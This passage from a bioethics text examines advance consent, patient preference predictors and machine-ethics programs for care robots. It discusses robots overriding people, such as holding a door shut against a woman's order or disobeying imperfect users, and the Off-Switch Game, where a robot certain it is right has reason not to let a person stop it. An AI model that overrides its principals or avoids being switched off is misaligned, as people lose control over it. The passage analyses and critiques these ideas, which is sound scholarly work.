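Philosophers have worried that such devices could alter people's personalities or their sense of being in control. Haeusermann, Lechner and colleagues looked for these effects by observing clinic visits and interviewing 12 patients with the RNS System and their caregivers (*Closed-Loop Neuromodulation and Self-Perception in Clinical Treatment of Refractory Epilepsy*, 2021). Participants generally did not attribute changes in personality or self-perception to the device, but it did change how they thought about their illness, partly because patients and doctors could look at the recordings together.

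*Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2019) reports stronger reactions among six people interviewed after trying an implant that warned them of seizures. Some felt more confident and more in control, while others experienced distress, a loss of control or a break in their sense of who they were. The implant only gave warnings and did not stimulate the brain, so a machine can evidently disturb people's sense of control just by warning them of what their brain is about to do.

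With 12 patients in one study and six in the other, it is impossible to say how common such reactions are. People with epilepsy may also welcome an automatic response because a seizure takes away their control anyway. Stimulation for depression raises a harder problem, because it is meant to change how the patient feels, and so might change whether she wants to keep the device. If it made her content with everything, her contentment with the device would be poor evidence that she still consented to it. Her doctors could agree with her beforehand on regular reviews, some of them with the stimulation turned down if that is safe. (Volunteering for the God Machine, an imaginary device that alters people's intentions, comes under "The God Machine argument and the question of authority".)

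### Ulysses and the mast

Someone with a defibrillator agrees to a treatment she may be unable to ask for later. A treatment is harder to justify if the person can refuse it when the time comes, and does. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and tells them to tie him to the mast, and to tie him tighter if he begs them to let him go. He does beg, and they tighten the ropes, then untie him once the ship is out of earshot.

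A Ulysses contract is an agreement in which a person asks others to overrule her later despite her objections. Psychiatrists and lawyers call the medical version a self-binding directive. Someone with bipolar disorder, for example, might ask to be taken to hospital the next time she becomes manic, knowing that she will then insist she has never felt better. Ulysses's crew could see when they had reached and left the Sirens' island, but people often disagree about when mania has begun.

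Dutch law has provided for self-binding since 2008, and the Compulsory Mental Health Care Act has governed it since 2020. A person with capacity and the clinician responsible for her care draw up a declaration that sets out when she should receive compulsory care and what kind. When those circumstances arise, a court must still authorise the care.

### What people with bipolar disorder think

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people who might use these directives. The charity Bipolar UK emailed the survey to the 20,134 people on its mailing list in 2017. Of the 932 respondents with bipolar disorder who gave usable answers, 77 per cent thought self-binding was definitely or probably a good idea, and 10 per cent thought it was not.

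The researchers then analysed the reasons that 565 participants gave in their own words. Of these, 82 per cent were in favour, and 89 per cent of those in favour explained that illness distorted their thinking. Many described becoming a different person. One woman, who already gave staff permission to detain her if necessary, wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

Of the 65 opponents, 40 per cent held that their thinking was still valid when they were ill. One enjoyed being manic and found it productive, but thought no psychiatrist would ever believe that. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Others had practical worries, such as a directive becoming out of date or a controlling family influencing it.

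The 77 per cent figure is a better guide to respondents' opinions than the 82 per cent, because undecided people were much less likely to explain their answers. Neither figure shows what most people with bipolar disorder think, because only about 6 per cent of the mailing list, which included carers, completed a survey. The question was also rather mild. It was about whether a care plan should be respected even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode, with no mention of force.

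Still, many of the 565 respondents were speaking from experience, as 62 per cent had been in hospital for their mental health and 34 per cent had been detained. Supporters were more likely than opponents to have been detained, at 36 per cent against 25. An earlier report on the survey, *Why have I not been told about this?*, likewise found that interest in self-binding was associated with having received compulsory treatment, and with trust in mental health services. People who hated being detained may have lost that trust, and may also have left the mailing list.

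### Which self has authority

The case for following the earlier self's instructions rests on what that self knows and on who bears the consequences. A woman who has been manic four times knows what the fifth episode will probably be like. When it is over, she will have to live with any debts or broken marriage it caused. Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, defended a related view about dementia in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He argued that respecting a person's autonomy means respecting the decisions she made about her life as a whole while she was competent, even if she wants something else after losing her capacity.

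The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that enforcing an advance directive sacrifices a person who exists now to the opinions of one who no longer does. The earlier self may also have misjudged what the later condition would be like. Dresser's objection is strongest in dementia, where the earlier self will never return and the patient may be happy. It is weaker in bipolar disorder, because the woman who signed the directive will probably be back within weeks and can then judge what the doctors did and revise the directive. Her gratitude would not prove that the treatment was justified, since the doctors might have persuaded her to see it their way, but her anger would be a strong reason to revoke the directive.

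The later self has a better claim if she still has capacity. A manic episode develops over days, and a directive may do most good at the beginning, when the woman has started spending but can still weigh the facts. Treating her then would overrule a capable adult because of a decision she has since changed. Gergel and colleagues report that some scholars would allow this, but most respondents seemed to assume that a directive applies only once the person can no longer make the decision. They mostly described a clear shift from sound to distorted thinking, which would make the problem rare. However, 12 respondents worried about whether capacity would really be impaired when others enforced the directive. Requiring loss of capacity delays some useful treatment, but without that requirement a person could sign away her right to change her mind.

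The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects involuntary treatment and tests of mental capacity altogether, but supports people's right to plan ahead. Gergel and colleagues point out that some people want to plan their own involuntary treatment, and refusing to let them also overrules them.

The April form gives the robot little support by these standards. If the woman is lucid, "open this door" withdraws her consent. If she is delirious, her order may not withdraw it, but the form does not mention doors, and she may never have had delirium before. A woman who had wandered out during an earlier infection and later asked her daughter to stop her next time would have given much better evidence of what she wanted.

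### Whether a machine may declare that the time has come

Even a clear directive needs someone to decide when it applies. Experimental devices for opioid overdose are a good test case for whether a machine may make that decision. An overdose kills by stopping breathing, often when the person is alone. Naloxone blocks the effect of opioids and can restore breathing within minutes, but an unconscious person cannot inject it.

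In *Closed-loop wearable naloxone injector system* (2021), Chan, Iyer and colleagues described a device, worn on the stomach, that tracks breathing and movement and injects naloxone when both stop. They tested its sensors on 25 people at a supervised injection site in Vancouver, without giving naloxone. In a separate test, 20 healthy volunteers lay still and held their breath for 15 seconds, and the device injected them. The injections showed that the mechanism worked, but they were also false positives, since nobody had overdosed. In 2024, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Brigham and Women's Hospital reported that an implanted device had reversed 96 per cent of overdoses in pigs. Neither result shows how often such a device would wrongly inject someone over months of ordinary life.

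If that rate turns out to be low, a machine may reasonably decide that the trigger has been met in this case. Waiting for a doctor could be fatal, and the sensors measure the danger itself, so the machine doesn't have to judge whether the person is thinking clearly. She can also prevent an injection by moving. A mistaken injection does little harm to someone who has taken no opioids, but it can put a dependent user into sudden withdrawal, with vomiting, pain and craving.

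Her consent still has limits. If a judge made wearing the device a condition of her release from prison, she may not have agreed freely. If she took the opioid in order to die, her consent may not cover the injection, and the sensors cannot detect her intent. The device should also call for help, because naloxone can wear off before the opioid does.

Mania is much less suited to an automatic trigger. A phone could detect that its owner is sleeping less, typing faster and spending money at three in the morning, but someone starting a business might do the same. A day's delay is usually acceptable, and the treatment may be weeks in a locked ward. The phone's owner could sensibly authorise it to alert her sister or her psychiatrist, who would then talk to her, but she should not authorise it to declare that she has lost capacity.

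Most people who overdose are not wearing an injector and have not signed anything. A passer-by who finds one of them unconscious, with blue lips, gives naloxone anyway, assuming the person would want to live.

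## Consent inferred for someone who cannot give it

The passer-by with the naloxone has no permission to treat the stranger and no way of getting it, yet hardly anyone thinks he wrongs her. The law of emergencies can justify treating her without supposing that she agreed, in some sense, to be saved. A machine that relied on that supposition could use it to excuse many kinds of intervention.

### The emergency rule

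In English common law, even a surgeon who cures a patient commits a battery if he operates without her consent and has no other justification. When the patient is an unconscious stranger, the justification is necessity, which requires that it be impracticable to communicate with her and that the treatment be what a reasonable person would choose in her best interests. The same principle protects a man who drags someone out of the path of a car. It also covers care given without a sudden emergency, such as washing and dressing a person who cannot communicate after a stroke. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* now governs most such care in England and Wales and keeps the best-interests test.

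A machine could easily overstep the limits of necessity. If a patient will soon wake, the surgeon should do only what the patient reasonably needs before then, because the patient can decide the rest herself. Nobody may step in when a more suitable person is available and willing to act. Necessity also does not permit an act against the person's known wishes, to the extent that she was able to form them rationally.

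The Ontario Court of Appeal applied this last limit strictly in *Malette v. Shulman* (1990). A doctor gave blood to an unconscious woman after a road accident, although a nurse had found a card in her purse identifying her as a Jehovah's Witness and refusing transfusions in all circumstances. The court held that the transfusion was a battery, even though it may well have saved her life, and upheld an award of 20,000 dollars.

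A doctor usually justifies emergency treatment without consent by saying he cannot ask the patient, but this patient had already refused blood on her card. If benefit alone justified emergency treatment, the card would have made no difference, since the blood helped her as much as it would have without the card.

Necessity gives the robot very little justification for a hold at the front door, because the woman can talk and her daughter can answer the telephone. Good evidence of delirium might excuse a hold of a minute or two until the daughter picks up, but hardly one that lasts until morning.

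### Implied, presumed and hypothetical consent

Implied consent is actual consent that a person gives by her conduct. A patient who rolls up her sleeve and holds out her arm to a nurse has agreed to the injection without saying so. An unconscious person cannot give implied consent because she cannot act.

Inferred consent is a judgement that someone who has not consented would do so if she could. It is usually called presumed consent when it rests on what people in general want, and it often takes the form of a default. Under an opt-out system of organ donation, for example, the authorities treat adults who have not registered an objection as willing donors. But not objecting to a default is weak evidence of wanting it. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who were donors by default were significantly more likely to stay enrolled than others were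 to sign up.

Hypothetical consent concerns what a particular person would decide if she knew the facts and could weigh them. Ronald Dworkin attacked the idea in a 1973 essay on John Rawls, who had defended principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them under fair conditions. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose a man would have sold his painting for $100 on Monday, not knowing it was valuable, and learns its value on Tuesday. It would be absurd to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed to on Monday.

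Dworkin allowed that a hypothetical agreement can draw attention to a good reason for doing something, but then the reason, not the agreement, justifies doing it. The passer-by's reason is that the stranger will die and cannot speak. What she would have said still matters because it shows whether the rescue fits her values, and a surgeon choosing between two reasonable operations should prefer the one she would have picked. But her hypothetical choice only guides how he uses his authority to operate, which must come from something else.

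Doctors and relatives who decide for an incapacitated adult often use substituted judgement: they try to choose as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others ought to decide the same way. A machine can help only with the factual question.

### Machines that predict a patient's wishes

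*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted.

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a "patient preference predictor" for such cases. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about the treatment they would want in imaginary medical situations, and about their age, gender, religion, education, attitudes and experiences. A statistical model would then estimate how likely a patient with given characteristics would be to want a given treatment. If most young women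 of S's background would refuse tube feeding, the model would predict that S would probably refuse it too.

Earp, Rid, Wendler and colleagues propose a personalised version. Engineers would further train a language model on text by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts, medical records, transcripts of conversations with her doctors, and her answers to questionnaires about treatment. They could give medical material more weight by training on it more often than on, say, her shopping history. Relatives could also answer questions about her.

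The model would estimate which treatment she would want, how she would want others to decide (for instance, how far to involve her family) and how strongly she held these preferences. For S, it might find in her own writing good evidence that she would want tube feeding to continue, even though most women like her would not. (Robots that infer what people want from their orders come under "Programs that decide when to overrule a person".)

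Both predictors are mainly meant to advise the relatives and doctors who make the decision. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, say they have not yet completed or formally tested a detailed prototype. They want its use to be optional and people to remain responsible for the decision. They also welcome a suggestion that the model could draft an advance directive for someone who can still read and correct it. Dworkin's objection does not apply to that use, because a person who signs the corrected draft has actually agreed to something.

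### How often relatives and machines are right

Relatives are often wrong about what a patient would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies that compared patients' preferences in 151 imaginary situations with the predictions of their surrogates, the people who would decide for them. Across 19,526 paired answers from 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the predictions were right 68 per cent of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen the surrogate or had already discussed treatment with them. According to *I Wish I Knew*, the only apparent effect of such discussions is that relatives are less likely to say they don't know.

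*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that relatives predict patients' wishes no better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with the 68 per cent accuracy figure. Earp and colleagues claimed more narrowly in 2024 that relatives do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best. Those are the cases in which the patient's wishes matter most. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* also cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences unpredictably, so even a perfect record of what a patient once wanted would sometimes be out of date.

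*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent test of a machine predictor, used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to train three models to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model was trained on demographic facts, another on information likely to be in medical records, and the third on richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6 per cent.

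The comparison with partners is informative because both predicted for people in the same sample. The comparison with the 68 per cent in the older review is much weaker because the questions and patients were different. Accuracy also depends on how much people agree. If 65 per cent of a group want resuscitation, a program that answers "yes" for everyone will be right 65 per cent of the time without using any information about individuals.

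Language models have had mixed results in predicting patients' choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients built from the choices of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient answered 48 questions about pairs of treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's answers, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5 per cent accuracy. With only five sample answers, its accuracy was 53 per cent, barely better than chance.

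*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that language models predicted a person's choices about allocating kidneys little or no better after seeing 20 of her other choices. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices was right up to 82 per cent of the time, so the choices evidently contained enough information, which the language models failed to use. In one part of *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, which was not about medicine, language models imitating particular people predicted those people's choices with less than 60 per cent accuracy.

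In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people in Singapore each trained a GPT-4o agent to decide about resuscitation for them in five situations, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. The agents agreed with the participants in 86.7 per cent of cases. But participants described their preferences to the agent in every round, so the agents may only have been applying wishes they had just been given, rather than inferring unstated ones. Six of the 15 could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them, and for such people even a mediocre predictor might be better than a stranger's guess.

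Earp and colleagues are encouraged by a study of 1,052 people who gave long interviews about their lives. Models that used the interviews matched the participants' survey answers about 85 per cent as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers, for example, such a model gets 68 per cent right, not 85 per cent.

Researchers cannot check a prediction of what a patient would want if she dies, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed her mind. They therefore have to test predictors on people who can still answer, so the tests measure how well a machine predicts what people say they would want in a situation they are only imagining.

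### Whose reasons, and which patients

Some philosophers object to the original predictor even if it is accurate. On a strong version of this view, which Earp and colleagues attribute to Stephen John, a decision for S should rest only on reasons, values and evidence that she used or would have used. She presumably never refused a treatment on the ground that most women like her would refuse it.

The best reply is that if a guess made for the right kind of reason is wrong, S still gets a treatment she would have refused, perhaps for decades. Relatives don't reliably decide for the reasons she would have either. They tend to project their own wishes onto the patient, and some say openly that they go by what they think is best for her. This reply would be strong if the machine were much more accurate than the family, but a difference of two or three percentage points is a weak reason to set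 aside a husband's knowledge of his wife.

S might also care how others reach the decision. She might want her husband to make it even if he is more likely to be wrong. The personalised model would be used to predict this preference too, but then the evidence that she would have wanted a machine consulted would itself come from a machine. Her family can avoid this circularity by declining to use the model.

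Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, poses a dilemma for the personalised predictor (P4). If S once wrote to a friend that she would never want to live on a feeding tube, her family would do better to read the message itself, because training strips away when she wrote it and whether she was joking. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model falls back on patterns in its general training data and presents them in something like her voice. Her family usually can't tell whether a prediction comes from her own statements or from those general patterns. Marchegiani would prefer a program that finds the patient's own statements and shows them word for word, with their dates and sources.

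Such a program seems safer where a clear statement exists, but the dilemma leaves out evidence spread across many decisions. A single choice about a kidney may not reveal how a person will make the next one, yet 20 together predicted it fairly well. A patient's many small decisions about pain and risk might be similarly predictive. This favours some kind of prediction, though not necessarily by a language model, but it doesn't turn the decisions into consent. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* cites a warning from the ethics committee of SIAARTI, the Italian society for anaesthesia and intensive care, that digital traces and recorded conversations do not automatically count as an expressed wish.

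A predictor's average accuracy also doesn't show whose wishes it gets wrong. Suppose 95 of every 100 accident victims would accept a blood transfusion. A predictor that answers "yes" for all of them is 95 per cent accurate and wrong about everyone who would refuse. People with unusual convictions most need protection from other people's assumptions, and a predictor that relies on the majority's wishes will fail them most often. Close decisions are another weak point. In Cheng and colleagues' test, GPT-4 did better when the two treatments differed more obviously, which is when a family would probably need the least help.

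Some errors may depend on the patient's ethnicity. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have orders against resuscitation, partly because of historical mistrust and partly because of cultural differences. A model trained on records of these orders could mistake distrust of doctors for a wish to be resuscitated. A model based on the patient's own data should do much better, but only if there is enough of it.

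### One machine with both jobs

When a husband predicts what S would want, someone else has diagnosed her condition. The robot at the front door might make both the diagnosis and the prediction, using a single profile of the woman that it has built from nine months of conversations and records.

Suppose she is lucid and is going to meet her friend from church, whom she calls "my sister". The profile is correct except that it identifies "my sister" as the sister who died.

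| The robot's question | With the error | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Why is she going out? | To meet someone who is dead | To meet a friend off the first train |
| Can she make this decision? | Probably not | Probably |
| Would she agree to the held door if she were thinking clearly? | Yes, because nobody is coming | No, because her friend is coming |
| What happens? | The door stays shut | The door opens |

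The error leads the machine both to judge her incapable and to infer her consent. An engineer who read the log the next day would find two judgements that appeared to support each other. If each is wrong in one case in ten, both are wrong in one case in a hundred when the mistakes are independent, but in one case in ten when they always come from the same faulty profile. The second judgement then adds no protection.

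Her protests may not help. Earp and colleagues want their predictor to identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have refused it out of irrational fear, as when someone with a morbid fear of needles needs drugs through a drip. That is sensible advice for a family who knew the patient and the fear, but it gives a machine that also makes the diagnosis a second way to discount a refusal. The robot can treat "open this door" as a symptom tonight, and her earlier complaints about locked doors as an anxiety that doesn't reflect her real values. The emergency rule no longer applies when a refusal is known, but this robot could be programmed never to count anything she says as a refusal.

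The remedy is to base the two judgements on different evidence. The robot could test her capacity with facts they can both check, and let someone who doesn't rely on its profile of her judge what she would want. Her daughter may be no more accurate than the robot, but she will make different mistakes. If a predictor is right on 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions, the daughter is right on 68 per cent, and their errors are independent, they are right in 83 per cent of the cases where they agree. The daughter could also tell the robot who "my sister" is.

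## Programs that decide when to overrule a person

Even if the robot at the front door accurately estimates the woman's capacity and wishes, its program needs a rule for what to do when she refuses its advice. Researchers in machine ethics, which tries to give machines moral principles to act on, have taken two main approaches. Some programs score each option against a list of duties and learn from ethicists what to do when those duties conflict. Others treat a person's orders as evidence of what she values, then do whatever seems best by those values.

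### MedEthEx and the refused antibiotic

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen built MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers on a single dilemma, whether to accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) gives the example of a patient who refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The drug would almost certainly cure an infection that is otherwise likely to kill him.

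The program scores each option on three duties, using whole numbers from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. For respect for autonomy, accepting a refusal scores +2 if the health worker believes the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if not, while trying again to persuade the patient scores −1. The Andersons ruled out a score of −2 for this duty because they would not force treatment on a patient. These definitions give the following scores for the antibiotic case.

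| Duty | Accept the refusal | Try again |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | −2 | +2 |
| Do good | −2 | +2 |
| Respect autonomy | +2 | −1 |
| Simple total | −2 | +3 |

According to the ethicists whose judgements the program learns from, the correct answer is to accept the refusal, because the patient has made a fully autonomous decision about his own body. A program that only added up the scores would recommend trying again.

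Giving autonomy more weight does not solve the problem. The ethicists' judgements also imply that a health worker should try again if a refusal is not fully autonomous and would lead to even mild harm. There, trying again is 2 points ahead on harm and 2 points behind on autonomy, so a point of harm must weigh more than a point of autonomy. In the antibiotic case, trying again is 4 points ahead on harm and only 3 behind on autonomy, so the same weights would wrongly favour trying again.

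Anderson and colleagues therefore used inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for if-then rules consistent with a set of examples. There were 18 possible cases, which combined three levels of harm, three of lost benefit and two of autonomy. The program derived a rule from the right answers to four of them, and the rule also gave the right answers to the other 14. The rule, as the Andersons state it in their chapter of *Machine medical ethics*, is that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or forgo a major benefit.

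The health worker accepts the religious patient's refusal because it is fully autonomous. If the patient had instead refused out of an irrational fear of pills, the autonomy score for accepting would fall to +1 and the health worker would try again. The rule recommends trying again in seven of the 18 cases.

MedEthEx leaves the hardest question, whether the refusal is fully autonomous, to the health worker using it. The Andersons' conditions for autonomy are much like those given earlier, and include being sufficiently free of internal constraints, such as pain, irrational fears or values that are likely to change. The condition about changing values is risky because a recent convert might fail it however well he understood what he was refusing.

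MedEthEx's rule determines only when caregivers should reopen the conversation with a patient about her decision, though Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, describes it as a rule for when they should override that decision. None of the 18 cases includes force, so the program could not have learned when force is justified. An engineer who connected MedEthEx to a door lock would be using advice about whether to talk to someone to decide whether to lock her in.

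### What EthEl may do

The Andersons reused the rule in EthEl, a system that reminds people to take their medicine. EthEl can notify an overseer, such as a doctor or nurse, instead of trying again to persuade the patient. They installed it in a Nao, a 58-centimetre-tall humanoid robot that can walk to a patient, bring the medicine, talk to her and email the overseer.

A doctor or nurse first enters how much harm a missed dose could do, how soon the harm would occur and how much benefit the patient would lose. As time passes, the scores for harm and lost benefit get worse, until a reminder or a notification becomes the better option. Misselhorn considers this an advantage over a device that always calls the doctor after three refusals.

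The Andersons imagine EthEl working in an assisted living facility. A resident who is busy talking puts off taking his medicine, and the robot accepts this because little is at stake. When the robot reminds him a second time, he will soon be in severe pain without the medicine. He ignores the reminder, so the robot explains the problem and then fetches a nurse. The robot's possible actions do not include forcing him to take the medicine.

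In this story, the robot reports the resident without anyone first checking whether his refusal is autonomous, although the original rule depends on that. In a later version that Misselhorn describes, the machine notifies the overseer whenever a missed dose would do any harm or lose a large benefit, and follows the patient's decision only if no harm is likely and the lost benefit is small. MedEthEx would protect the religious patient from a second attempt at persuasion, but he could not stop this machine from reporting him.

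That may be acceptable if the nurse only asks him about it. But how mild a notification is depends on how people respond to it, and the school alerts described earlier sometimes led to detention.

In another chapter of *Machine medical ethics*, Joshua Lucas and Gary Comstock argue that the Andersons' duties give the same answer in their healthcare case as a form of utilitarianism, which judges acts only by the happiness they produce. If so, a program's agreement with ethicists about such cases is weak evidence that it contains the right moral theory, because the two theories might disagree about a case that nobody has tested.

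Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) later applied the approach to a simulated and a real robot for the care of older people. The robot chooses among charging its battery, looking for tasks, engaging with a patient, reminding her, warning her and notifying an overseer. Some of these abilities now exist in ordinary homes. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026) describes ElliQ, a home robot that can track its user's medicines and notify a caregiver if she feels unwell, but cannot manage her money, even if she asks it to.

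### METHAD

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD, a program meant to cover a much wider range of cases. It advises on whether to carry out a medical intervention, including when a patient is a child, lacks capacity or has left an advance directive. The user answers 20 questions, including how much the treatment might lengthen the patient's life, how likely it is to do harm and how far the patient can decide for herself.

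METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of 21 concepts, including autonomy and beneficence, joined by 54 weighted links. To update each concept, the program adds up the weighted values of the concepts that influence it and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. It repeats this until the numbers settle. A final value near 1 indicates strong support for the intervention, and one near 0 indicates strong opposition.

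Meier and colleagues found the weights with a genetic algorithm, which starts with random sets of weights, repeatedly combines the sets whose results come closest to the right answers, and occasionally makes random changes. The right answers came from published casebooks. Where the casebooks gave none, the team's ethicists judged what a hospital ethics committee would probably decide.

Meier and colleagues trained the program on two-thirds of 69 cases and tested it on the rest, then repeated this with different divisions of the cases. It matched the expected answer in 92 per cent of the training cases but only 75 per cent of the test cases. In testing, it did best on the 11 cases of patients who refused treatment (92 per cent) and worst on the three mental health cases (27 per cent). Three cases are far too few to measure its accuracy in mental health, but the result gives no reason to trust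 it with a delirious patient.

An early version of METHAD tended to recommend treating competent patients against their will. When such patients refused highly beneficial treatment, its output was 0.3 to 0.6 higher than it should have been. Many of its training cases paired a large gain in life expectancy and few side effects with a recommendation to treat. Meier and colleagues reduced the error by adding variations of cases in which autonomy was decisive.

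The mistake would be more serious than one by MedEthEx, because following METHAD's wrong advice to treat a patient could mean using force. When MedEthEx wrongly recommends trying again, the patient has to sit through an unwanted conversation. Adding more examples makes METHAD's error rarer but doesn't rule it out. A programmer could instead require the program to accept every refusal by a competent adult, whatever the network calculates. Meier and colleagues mention such a rule as an example of what older, symbolic programs can contain, but they chose a network because many clinical cases are less clear-cut. They do not intend METHAD to operate without supervision in the foreseeable future.

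### A robot with its user's values

Misselhorn objects to letting ethicists decide how a care robot should weigh its user's autonomy against her health. She follows the philosopher John Rawls in holding that reasonable people can weigh the same values differently, even after careful thought. She concludes that when a decision mainly affects the person receiving care, that person has a special claim to decide how to weigh them. The Andersons later tried to take account of public opinion, but Misselhorn thinks this would only add the majority's paternalism to the experts'.

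She also criticises Christopher Cloos's proposed Utilibot, which would monitor its user's pulse, blood pressure and temperature and choose the action most likely to benefit the user's health. Such a robot might keep the lucid woman indoors because it can measure her fever but not her wish to see a friend.

Misselhorn proposes a robot that acts as a "moral avatar", an extension of its user's moral character. Designers would first interview older people to find out which values matter to them in care. Each user would then choose between options in a series of imaginary situations, and the robot would infer how she ranks values such as health, privacy and autonomy. It would keep adjusting the ranking as she corrected its decisions. For example, if she cared a lot about autonomy and little about health risks, the robot would interrupt her less often when she had not moved for a while.

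The avatar could protect its user from relatives who want to impose their own values. But Misselhorn accepts that it may misread its user and that its workings may be hard to understand, so the user must be able to overrule it at any time. She also worries that care robots could leave people isolated. She doubts that automation is the only answer to a shortage of carers, since richer countries could admit more workers from abroad.

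She intends the avatar only for people who are physically frail but not cognitively impaired. That excludes many likely users of care robots. According to Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, nearly 22 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over have mild cognitive impairment.

The deluded woman at the front door shows why the restriction is necessary. If she can always overrule the avatar, it must open the door when she tells it to. Otherwise, it is holding her to the values she expressed when she was well. That would be a Ulysses contract without the usual safeguards, because choosing between imaginary situations in the spring did not amount to agreeing to be locked in.

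### Whether robots should be obedient

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) consider a robot whose only goal is to do what is best for its user by her own values. She knows these values, but the robot has to learn them from her orders.

In their model, each action has measurable features, such as how much warmth or company it would provide. Its value to her is

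value = θ₁ × feature₁ + θ₂ × feature₂ + … + θₙ × featureₙ,

where each θ is how much she cares about that feature. Before each action she gives an order, which the robot may follow or ignore. She is more likely to order actions that are better for her, but she sometimes makes mistakes. A number called β sets how often. If β is close to 0, she almost always gives the best order, and if it is very large, her orders are practically random.

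Suppose opening the front door is worth 4 to the woman if she prefers company to rest, and −6 if she prefers rest. Keeping it shut is worth 0. The robot at first treats the two possibilities as equally likely, and then she orders it to open the door.

- If she gives the right order 90 per cent of the time, the expected value of opening the door is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3, so the robot opens it.
- If she gives the right order only 55 per cent of the time, the expected value is 0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 6 = −0.5, so the robot keeps it shut.

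The robot obeys her only if she is right more than 60 per cent of the time. A machine diagnosis of delirium would lower the robot's estimate of how often she is right, and so could lead it to disobey her.

Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the person is perfectly rational. Such a person always orders the best action, so the robot can never improve on her order. If a person makes mistakes, a robot that has seen enough of her orders can learn her values well enough to recognise some of the mistakes and do better by disobeying. In the long run, it obeys only when her order is the best one.

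Nobody is "perfectly rational" in the sense of always choosing what is best by their own values. The proof therefore supports occasionally disobeying anyone, including the lucid woman, and gives the robot no reason to wait for a finding of malfunction or incapacity.

However, the proof assumes that the robot has an accurate model of the person. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, Milli and colleagues varied how many features the robot's model included. A robot whose model was missing some features disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than one that obeyed every order. A robot whose model also included irrelevant features was more obedient and still did better than one that obeyed every order.

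A missing feature causes disobedience because the robot cannot explain an order that depends on that feature. If the robot at the front door considers warmth, sleep and health but not friendship, the lucid woman's order makes no sense in its model, so it wrongly treats her as mistaken.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model of a person's values is missing something. If the model is right, a robot that estimates those values by maximum likelihood should nearly always agree with an order it considers in isolation. In their simulation, the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often it would have agreed with each one considered this way. If it would often have disagreed, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing from its model, and equally well when none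 were. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

A related model offers a reason for a robot to let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell describe a robot that can act at once, switch itself off or let a person decide. Suppose the action is worth 4 or −6 to her with equal probability, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of −1. If she always knows which it is, letting her decide is worth 2, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one. But if she decides wrongly 40 per cent of the time, letting her decide is worth 0, which is no better than switching off without asking. And if the robot is already certain that the action is good, any chance that she will stop it by mistake is a reason not to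 ask. (Inagaki and Sheridan's model of a similar choice in driving comes under "Who has the last word between a pilot or driver and the machine".)

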